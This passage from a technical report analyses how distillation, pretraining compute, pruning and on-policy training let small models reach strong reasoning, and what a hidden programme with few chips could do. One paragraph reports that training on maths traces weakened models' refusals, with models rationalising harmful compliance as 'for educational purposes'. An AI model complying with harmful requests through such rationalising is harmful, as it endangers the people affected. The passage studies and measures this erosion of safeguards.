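To explain the gains on harder problems, Sun and colleagues sorted the AIME 2024 problems into four levels by how well existing models did on them. On the hard level, students trained on about a thousand examples scored around 25%. Accuracy then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples and levelled off near 65%, even for a student trained on about a million OpenThoughts examples. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with large-scale RL, did better, as did a model that could run code. None of the models did well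 on the hardest level.

Long solutions fail more often because every step is a chance to go wrong. If step i succeeds with probability s_i and the steps are independent, the whole solution succeeds with probability

P = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_n

Sun and colleagues split one hard geometry problem into four steps. The s1.1 model solved them 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an expected success rate of 33% on the whole problem, which the model solved in three of eight attempts, or 37.5%. Small improvements in each step can greatly improve the overall success rate. A ten-step solution would succeed 35% of the time if each step were 90% reliable, and 82% of the time if each were 98% reliable.

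On this account, the model learns how to approach a problem from a thousand traces, and further examples make it more reliable at carrying the approach through. This is consistent with the small-data students' ability to solve about as many AIME 2024 problems as R1 when given eight attempts. But traces may also add some new approaches. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) compared models' distinct solution paths before and after training and found that SFT increased the number of correct paths, while RL mainly reduced the number of incorrect ones. The four levels are also based on very few problems, and the jump at the medium level is partly a result of how Sun and colleagues defined the levels, since they used the small-data students' own results.

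Huang and Guo's student model did about 15% worse on average when trained on 15,000 OpenThoughts examples than on 1,000. They attribute this to near-duplicates in the data, but the fixed length of training may be a simpler explanation. They report training all models for 240 steps of 48 examples, or 11,520 examples in total. If that also applied here, the student went through the smaller set more than eleven times but did not finish one pass through the larger set.

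Ren and colleagues found that repeating examples helps a lot when the traces are long. With the same number of training steps and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass over 20,000 gave 48.0%. More examples also helped when the model saw each one eight times, with eight passes over the full 20,000 giving 66.0%, though this took eight times as much training.

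### Small tests and leaked questions

Much of this evidence comes from a single contest, AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. A model that would solve half of all such problems could easily score between a third and two thirds on one set of 30. Test settings add more variation. Different groups measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 16.5%, 16.7% and 26.7% on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek's 32B student at 58.3%, 66.7% and 72.6%. Li and colleagues trained the same model as Bespoke Labs on the same 17,000 examples and got 56.7%, while Bespoke Labs got 63.3%. A difference of less than about ten points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

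Contamination is a more serious worry, because Qwen2.5 may have seen the test questions in pretraining. One way to check is to see whether a model can complete a question from its first part. The best-known result comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), as cited by Anand (2026) in *How Much Is Left Matters*. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. Averaged over 16 attempts, it also answered 45.5% of the problems correctly from 60% of the text, compared with 68.5% from the full text.

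AIME 2024 may have leaked too. When given only 40% of each problem, the same model answered 14.2% correctly, compared with 18.3% when given the whole problem. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models, too, could often complete questions from older tests but almost never those from AIME 2025.

Anand found that the completion test produces false alarms when only a few words are missing, because they are easy to guess. After correcting for this by comparing models from different families, Anand still found signs of memorisation specific to Qwen2.5. They appeared on 11.4% of MATH-500 problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on at most 1.6% for models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. Two of DeepSeek's students showed almost none, even though they started from Qwen2.5-Math models. Anand suggests that distillation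 may remove a model's ability to recite a question while leaving the benefit of having seen it, so a base model may have memorised questions even if its student shows no sign of it.

The 2025 AIME offers a better check because it took place in February 2025, after the release of both Qwen2.5 and R1. Muennighoff and colleagues collected most of the scores below. Those for the base model and the 920-example student come from Hu and colleagues.

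| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, base model | – | 16.8 | 8.3 |
| s1, Gemini traces | 1,000 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| s1.1, R1 traces | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 56.3 | 44.6 |
| Hu and colleagues' student | 920 | 61.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 800,000 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| R1 | – | 79.8 | 70.0 |

Every model scored lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Huang and Guo interpret gaps of 10 to 20 points as a sign of leaked questions, though the 2025 problems may also have been harder. Even so, distillation on the 920 examples raised the base model's score by about 42 points on AIME 2025, nearly as much as on AIME 2024. Similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were already online, so it is not a perfectly clean test either. But on another contest from February 2025, run by Harvard and MIT students, Hu and colleagues' distilled model scored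 34.6%, compared with 1.9% for its base model.

The scores in the table also favour elicitation more than DeepSeek's own scores do. On AIME 2025, students trained on about a thousand R1 traces matched the student trained on 800,000 traces.

### Beyond mathematics, and what the training damages

Earlier studies had concluded that SFT mostly makes models memorise, while RL teaches skills that carry over to other subjects. Ren and colleagues reproduced that result only when they stopped training early. After one pass over 20,000 mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B, their 14B student was much better at mathematics, hardly better at some other subjects and worse at following instructions. It recovered with further passes, and after eight it had improved in all these areas. Its answers first grew very long, full of unproductive exploration, and then became shorter as its scores rose.

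| Qwen3-14B-Base after training on | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with full traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

The improvement in programming and science depended on the traces used for training. Training on human-written solutions, which often skipped steps, made performance worse across many areas. The student's size also mattered. With the same mathematics traces, 4B and 8B students improved less than the 14B one, and a 1.7B student gained little or got worse on every test. It kept writing long answers without reasoning better. DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned to solve contest problems, but it was trained on 40 times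 as many examples and started from a base model specialised in mathematics.

The same training weakened the models' refusals. Ren and colleagues gave three models harmful requests before and after training on the mathematics traces, and all three complied far more often afterwards. Typically, the model began with a warning, reasoned that the information could be "for educational purposes", and then supplied it. Such rationalising appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training on the solutions alone and 67.3% after training on the full traces. The researchers suspect the model learns to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treats its own refusal as another obstacle. A hidden programme that used this training only to improve its model's mathematics would thus weaken the model's safeguards unintentionally.

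## Qwen2.5 and the pretraining that distilled models rely on

Most of the student models described so far started from Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024. Training these students by distillation took between a few GPU-hours and a few GPU-months. Alibaba's pretraining took far more compute, and anyone who wants to repeat the distillation needs a base model of similar quality.

### What Alibaba spent on the base models

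Alibaba published Qwen2.5 in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the models were pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for Qwen2. The table below gives estimates of the training compute, assuming 6 FLOP per parameter per token and that each model trained on all the data once. The last column shows how long the training would take on 48 H100s, since a hidden programme has at most a few dozen chips.

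| Base model | Parameters | Pretraining FLOP | H100-days | Time on 48 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 billion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4,800 | 100 days |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 8.2 × 10²³ | 24,000 | 16 months |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 102,000 | 5.8 years |

Training DeepSeek's 32B student took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/1,700 of the compute used to train its base model. Training s1 took about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1/760,000 of its base model's compute. s1 also started from a version of its base model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned on over a million examples and improved with RL.

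Alibaba used its older Qwen2 models to help prepare the data. They scored and filtered the text and sorted it by subject, so that Alibaba could include less text from online shopping, social media and entertainment and more from science and technology. Two Qwen2 models with 72 billion parameters wrote additional text on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Qwen2.5 is therefore partly a product of distillation. By the same rule, pretraining a 72B model on Qwen2's 7 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as pretraining Qwen2.5-32B.

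DeepSeek made its distilled 8B model by training Qwen3-8B further, so the model still depends on Qwen's pretraining. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues at Lenovo (2026) estimated that pretraining Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.26 million H100-hours, and that the distilled model took 622 H100-hours. They concluded that distillation was over 2,000 times more compute-efficient, but the 622 hours cover only the distillation step. The distilled model's total compute is the sum of the two figures, about 0.05% more than the base model alone.

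The 622-hour figure is also uncertain. Wani and colleagues assumed 750 tokens per training sample, whereas DeepSeek's original distillation data averaged 5,355. They also counted all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters for every token, although each token uses only 37 billion. These errors partly cancel out.

### The same examples on an older base model

Ye and colleagues tested how much the base model matters by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on LIMO's 817 examples. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but Alibaba trained the newer one on better data, especially in mathematics and code.

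| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, after the 817 examples | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before them | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, after them | 57.1 | 94.8 |

After the same training, the newer model scored 34.4 points higher than the older one on MATH-500 and 47.1 points higher on AIME. Even with the examples, the older model did worse than the newer one did without them. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how much mathematics the newer model had seen in pretraining. By their figures, Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical text, about twice the size of Llama 2's entire training data.

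The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of pretraining. Both models had already been fine-tuned, and Qwen2.5's fine-tuning included worked mathematics and RL. Qwen2.5 may also have memorised some of the MATH-500 questions, but memorisation can hardly explain such a large gap on both tests. The Countdown experiment, in which a weaker base model gained almost nothing from the same traces, also suggests that pretraining matters.

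### How much compute distillation saves in pretraining

Distillation can also replace part of pretraining. In logit-level distillation, the student is trained on ordinary text to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that developers increasingly use distillation to pretrain the best small models.

The most thorough study of the savings is Apple's *Distillation Scaling Laws*, which covers models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. It measures quality by the loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A loss of 2.4 corresponds to a typical probability of 9%, and a loss of 2.2 to 11%. For ordinary pretraining with N parameters and D tokens, the loss follows

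L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their training runs. For a student with N_S parameters that trains on D_S tokens, they found

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′ / N_S^α′ + B′ / D_S^β′)^γ′

L_T is the teacher's loss, and L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through L_T. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, bringing its loss closer to the teacher's. The square bracket describes how the benefit changes as the teacher becomes much better than the student.

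A better teacher helps only up to a point. The fitted formula predicts that a student with 200 million parameters reaches a loss of 2.48 after ordinary training on 128 billion tokens. A teacher with a loss of 2.2 lowers this to 2.45, but a stronger teacher with a loss of 2.0 lowers it only to 2.47, and one with a loss of 1.8 raises it to 2.50, which is worse than having no teacher. These differences are no larger than the formula's error of about 1%, but the measured students show the same reversal. The researchers call this the capacity gap. Their explanation is that a strong teacher has learned patterns the student cannot represent, and trying to imitate them interferes with what the student could have learned.

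The compute is approximately

FLOP ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

The first term covers training the student, and the second covers computing the teacher's probabilities. The third, for training the teacher on D_T tokens, applies only if no teacher exists yet. With a 7B student and a 32B teacher, the second term is larger than the first. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a large teacher uses compute that could have trained the student for longer.

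Distillation outperforms ordinary pretraining only under two conditions. First, the teacher must already exist or have other uses, because training a teacher for a single student always takes more compute than training the student directly. Second, the amount of training the student receives must stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary pretraining matches and then outperforms distillation.

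Within these limits, the savings are modest. A student with 500 million parameters needs about three quarters of the usual compute to reach a loss of 2.4, and one with 10 billion needs about half to reach 2.2. These figures probably assume that the teacher already exists. The appendix to *Distillation Scaling Laws* gives them for the case in which the teacher also needs training, but the paper finds that this case never saves compute.

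Halving the compute for Qwen2.5-7B would leave about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, 40 times this report's limit for modest compute. Even that may be optimistic, because Qwen2.5-7B may lie beyond the threshold. It was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which is about 2,400 per parameter and 35 times the most that Apple tested. The formula also provides little evidence about reasoning, because most of Apple's models scored close to chance on the mathematics test. The researchers expect their broader findings to hold for students that learn only from a teacher's text, but they did not test this.

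### Pruning a large model first

Larger savings are possible if the student doesn't start from scratch. Pruning removes the least important parts of a trained model, such as whole layers or channels within them. Further training then restores lost performance, often with the original model as the teacher.

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that 8B and 4B models made from a 15B model each needed 40 times fewer training tokens than they would have from scratch. But total compute for all three models fell only by a factor of 1.8, because the 15B model still needed its full training.

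*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral used this method to make three base models. Mistral started with a 24B model, Mistral Small 3.1, and cut it down to 14B. It compared the size of the signal entering and leaving each layer and kept the layers that changed it most. It then trained the 14B model to match the parent's probabilities, pruned the result to 8B, and repeated the process to get to 3B. Each model was trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3.

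| Base model | MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | TriviaQA (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24B, the parent | 82.7 | 79.3 | 55.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.0 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.7 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 79.3 | 68.1 | 62.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 73.5 | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

Training the 14B model took about 1.3 to 4 × 10²³ FLOP, including the compute used to run the parent as teacher but not the parent's own pretraining. That is 8 to 23 times less than Qwen3 14B took. As the models shrank, they lost factual knowledge much faster than mathematical skill, the same pattern as in DeepSeek's students.

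Mistral also ran into the capacity gap. Its larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3 was a worse teacher for pretraining than the 24B parent, even ignoring its higher cost, but it helped in later fine-tuning. This helps a hidden programme, because a medium-sized open-weight model would be enough for the stage that needs a teacher's probabilities, and the strongest teachers matter mainly in stages that need only their text.

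Part of pruning's advantage comes from the training the original model has already had. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained an 8B model on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of it, and trained the rest on another 50 billion. When they pruned by narrowing every layer, the model averaged 66.3% on eight simple tests. A model of the same shape trained from scratch scored 59.9% after 50 billion tokens and 67.5% after 250 billion. Methods that delete individual parameters kept a slight lead over training from scratch in most comparisons, but the models they produce run hardly any faster. With 81% of the model removed, the pruned version was no better than one trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens.

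The comparison is even less favourable to pruning when measured in compute. Training the 8B parent and then the pruned model took about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, while training from scratch on 250 billion tokens took 6.8 × 10²¹. But someone who downloads the parent only has to train on the last 50 billion tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 39 H100-days. People can therefore make small base models from one large open-weight model even if nobody publishes small ones.

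### Small base models in 2026

The newest small base models come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 also released the training data, the code and 1,707 intermediate versions. Training the largest model took about a week on 128 NVIDIA B300 chips, which agrees well with the estimate based on its size and token count.

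| Base model | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | H100-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | 18 trillion | 3.3 × 10²³ | 9,700 |
| SmolLM3 3B (2025) | 11.2 trillion | 2.1 × 10²³ | 6,000 |
| Ministral 3 3B, with its teacher's work | 1–3 trillion | 0.7–2 × 10²³ | 1,900–5,700 |
| Olmicro 2.7B (2026) | 5.27 trillion | 8.5 × 10²² | 2,500 |
| Olmicro 275M (2026) | 0.62 trillion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 30 |

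In Ai2's tests, Olmicro 2.7B averaged 56.5 points and SmolLM3 averaged 56.7. Olmicro therefore reached about the same quality with 2.4 times less compute, some 16 months later, which would mean the compute needed for a given quality halves in about a year. An earlier gain came faster. In its March newsletter, Ai2 (2026) reported that Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model with a new architecture, matched the accuracy of Olmo 3, which was only a few months old, on a broad knowledge test with 49% fewer tokens.

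Neither comparison gives a reliable rate. Ai2 also found that Falcon-H1, from May 2025, scored higher than Olmicro with similar compute. By that comparison, efficiency at this size has not improved in a year and a half. Differences between developers can also be larger than a year of progress. Alibaba rates Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as competitive with Meta's 405B model, which took nearly five times as much compute and came out only two months earlier.

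If the compute needed did halve every year, training a base model as good as Qwen2.5-7B would take only 10²² FLOP about six years after the original, around 2031. Faster chips also shorten training runs. A B300 did about three times as much work per day on Olmicro as an H100 does at 40% of its peak speed.

Two base models can also score the same on general tests without being equally good starting points for reasoning. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news page, RL raised Olmicro 2.7B from 37.4% to 77.3% on MATH-500, but it still trailed some base models that had trained more heavily on mathematics and code. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which started from one of those models, scored 83.9%.

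### With and without a base model to download

A programme that downloads a base model gets the result of 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining as a file. Qwen2.5-32B is 65 gigabytes, small enough for a portable drive. Most Qwen2.5 sizes carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them. Copies are too widespread for any later rule to recall them all. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts over three million models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news page.

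Companies publish large models too. In October 2026, Mistral put the weights of a trillion-parameter model on the site, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. If companies stopped publishing models, a hidden programme would still have the last generation it had downloaded. Better traces could still improve its student models, but LIMO's result on Qwen1.5 suggests that an ageing base model would eventually limit them.

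A programme that must pretrain its own base model is in a much weaker position, but not a hopeless one. It could repeat the training of Olmicro 2.7B in about 51 days on 48 H100s, or about 19 days on 48 B300s. That training takes 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, more than eight times the report's limit for modest compute. Whether it would break a cap depends on the threshold. Ai2's data and code would spare the programme much of the preparation, but a ban strict enough to remove every open-weight model would probably remove the data and code too.

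Without open-weight models, the programme would also have no parent model to prune and no teacher whose probabilities it could use. It could buy text from a commercial model, but not enough for pretraining. At $50 per million tokens, the price AIAIAI.FYI lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Olmicro's 5.27 trillion tokens would cost about $260 million.

After RL, the model might do about as well on MATH-500 as GPT-4o, which scored 74.6%, but it would contain far less knowledge. To pretrain a base model like Qwen2.5-32B within six months, however, the programme would need about 560 H100s running continuously.

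## Qwen3 and three ways to learn from a larger model

Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 successor to Qwen2.5, is a family of eight open-weight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba put only the two flagship models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B (which has 22 billion active parameters), through its full sequence of fine-tuning and RL. It distilled the other six from these two. Much like DeepSeek's students, the small models first trained on text written by the larger ones. Then each small model wrote its own answers and learned to match a larger model's probabilities for every token.

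| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.7 | 15.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 36.8 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 65.6 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3 | 70.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.4 | 70.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, teacher | 81.4 | 72.9 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, teacher | 85.7 | 81.5 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student, for comparison | 72.6 | 49.6 | 62.1 |

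The 4B model beat DeepSeek's 32B student in both contests, despite having an eighth of the parameters. Better distillation explains only part of this, because Alibaba also pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as it used for Qwen2.5. On GPQA Diamond, the 4B model was six points behind the 32B student, and the 0.6B model did little better than guessing.

### The three losses

Each distillation method trains the student to reduce a different loss. In the formulas below, y_t is the token at position t of a text. The teacher and student assign token v probabilities p_T(v) and p_S(v) at that position, given the question and all earlier tokens.

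Sequence-level distillation uses text that the teacher has written:

L = −Σ_t ln p_S(y_t)

This is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, applied to the teacher's text.

Logit-level distillation compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token:

L = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v) ln[p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, or forward KL. It measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's and is zero only if they are identical. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, which has 151,669 tokens in Qwen3. The text can come from the teacher or from any other collection.

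On-policy distillation uses text that the student has written, and usually swaps the two models in the formula:

L = Σ_t Σ_v p_S(v) ln[p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

This is reverse KL. "Policy" is the RL term for how a model chooses its next step, so on-policy text comes from the model being trained and off-policy text comes from elsewhere.

Suppose that only three tokens could come next. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then

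Forward KL = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.184

Reverse KL = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.192

Both are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The cross-entropy in this example, averaged over the tokens the teacher might write, is 0.986. Of this, 0.802 is the teacher's own uncertainty, which no student can remove, and the other 0.184 is the forward KL. With enough text, sequence-level distillation therefore trains the student towards the same goal as logit-level distillation on the teacher's text. The student learns more slowly because it gets one sampled token at each position instead of all the probabilities.

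Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalises a student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher might write. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability and mainly penalises writing tokens the teacher would not. The difference is clearer with an overconfident student that gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Its forward KL is 0.59, but its reverse KL is only 0.28 because it nearly always picks the teacher's most probable token.

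A small model often can't imitate everything its teacher does, and reverse KL lets it settle on one good way of answering. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrated this with a toy teacher whose output distribution had several peaks and a student that could represent only one. After training on samples from the teacher, the student spread its probability over all the outputs, including poor ones between the peaks. An on-policy method made it concentrate on a peak it could reproduce.

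### Why the student should write the text

During sequence-level distillation, the student learns to predict the next token of text that the teacher wrote. When people use the student, it continues its own text. An early mistake can put it in a context unlike any in the teacher's text, where it is more likely to make another. Long reasoning makes this worse because the errors compound over thousands of tokens. Reasoning traces contain mistakes and corrections, which is one reason SFT on them works so well, but these are the teacher's mistakes and may differ from the ones the student makes.

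*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares the three methods to ways of learning chess. Sequence-level distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner faces. RL is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades every move the beginner makes.

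In practice, the student writes an answer and the teacher reads it once, computing the probability it would have given to each token. Each token then gets the reward

r_t = ln p_T(y_t) − ln p_S(y_t)

In the three-token example, the student gets a reward of +0.56 for producing the teacher's most probable token and −0.69 for either of the others. The average reward over tokens sampled from the student is −0.192, which is the negative of the reverse KL. The teacher therefore only needs to supply one number per token, rather than its probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

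Thinking Machines shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A 4B student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The 235B teacher gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what the student had already written.

Scoring also takes little compute time. A model must generate text one token at a time but can process an existing text in a single pass, which uses the chips much more efficiently. In on-policy distillation, the small model generates the text and the large model only scores it.

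### Alibaba's comparison on one small model

Alibaba compared RL with on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B. Both runs started from a version that had been through only the off-policy stage and used only math and code questions.

| Qwen3-8B after | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
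| RL added | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation added | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than RL on every test with a tenth of the GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, distillation cost $3,600 and RL about $36,000. As in DeepSeek's comparison, these figures leave out the cost of developing the teachers. RL had raised the AIME 2024 score of one teacher, the 235B model, from 70.1% to 85.1%.

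The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also argues that on-policy distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while RL did not. With distillation, the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. RL left both figures unchanged. Each gain is only one extra problem, which is too little to settle whether distillation adds ability or only brings out ability the student already had.

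### The Thinking Machines replication

Thinking Machines tested the method with public models and data. It first used SFT to train Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from QwQ-32B, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. It then compared two ways to reach 70%.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Teacher FLOP | Student FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: SFT on 400,000 prompts | 60 | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
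| Continued SFT, up to 2 million prompts | about 70 (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation instead | 70 | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation took about 150 training steps, with 77,000 prompts and four attempts at each. Thinking Machines calculated that it used one-ninth as much compute as further SFT if the teacher's answers already existed, and about one-thirtieth as much if the teacher still had to generate them.

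These savings apply only to the last ten points. Including the compute used to reach the starting point, the SFT route takes about 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, 4.4 times the on-policy route's 1.4 × 10²¹. The SFT figure is also extrapolated to five times as many prompts as Thinking Machines used.

Thinking Machines ended up using Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B, though the table counts the larger model's compute. Alibaba had made Qwen3-8B by distillation, starting from the same base model as the student. The experiment therefore shows how little compute it takes to copy a finished model's training back into its base model, which is easier than moving a large model's ability into a small one.

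Thinking Machines measured this more directly in a second experiment. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than ten steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. Even a student trained on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics question nearly matched the teacher. Thinking Machines suggests that most of the compute in RL goes into searching for a good strategy, while a student only has to learn the one already found.

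Others could repeat the work almost immediately. *On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL* (Tang, 2025), published on 7 November 2025, provides scripts for running the method in free software. A hidden programme could also obtain the necessary hardware. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) used 8 H100s to train a 1.7B student and 32 to train 4B and 8B students, with a 30B mixture-of-experts model as the teacher for the larger two.

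### Merging specialists in 2026

Frontier developers now use on-policy distillation mainly to combine skills from different fields in one model. RL in one field tends to damage what a model learned in another, so developers train a separate specialist for each field and distil all of them into a single student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that these teachers are usually no larger than the student. They start from the same base model and differ only in their later training.

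For DeepSeek's V4 models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialists and the loss

L = Σ_i w_i KL(p_S ‖ p_i)

Here p_i is the probabilities of specialist i, w_i is its weight, and the KL is the reverse KL, computed on text the student wrote. The mathematics specialist guides the student on mathematics, the coding specialist on code, and so on. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same method with twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each, keeping one at a time on a GPU.

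The results for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), show where the method works and where it doesn't.

| Test | Student before | Student after | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (work on a command line) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
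| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The student surpassed its teacher on command-line tasks but gained almost nothing on Humanity's Last Exam. According to NVIDIA, this is because the teacher can only give feedback on what the student writes, so a student that almost never tries the reasoning a question needs gets no useful feedback. The reasoning specialist had improved on that exam through RL and SFT on 40 billion tokens, mostly reasoning written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So text from a stronger model had helped add an ability that on-policy distillation then largely failed to pass on.

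A short round of SFT on the teachers' data beforehand helped in some areas. On BrowseComp, the student reached 44.4% with it and 33.0% without it, but it made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits when merging six specialists that had moved far from their common starting point. Plain on-policy distillation recovered only 30% of the specialists' average gain, and SFT on their correct answers recovered 11%. An improved recipe, which started from an average of all the models' parameters and trained on questions that only the specialist could answer, recovered 97%. However, the specialists' average gain was only 3.6 points, and the advantage over simpler methods may not be general. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation did as well as on-policy distillation.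 Liang and colleagues attribute such results to specialists that had stayed close to their starting point.

Developers also disagree about how much information the teacher should give the student. DeepSeek uses the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary because scoring only the tokens the student had written made training noisy and often unstable. NVIDIA found that matching more of the teacher's probabilities did not help and made some results worse. *Motif 3* (2026) merged seven specialists using only the teacher's probability for each token the student had written, so that much information is enough in at least some large projects.

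### What each method needs from the teacher

Anyone who has the teacher's weights can use all of these methods, but someone using a commercial model through an API gets only what its owner chooses to return.

| Method | What the teacher must provide | Available from commercial models? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | Text alone | Yes |
| SFT on reasoning | Text with reasoning traces | From some; others hide the traces |
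| Approximate logit-level distillation | Probabilities of the top tokens at each position | From some, usually up to 20 tokens |
| Full logit-level distillation | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary | No |
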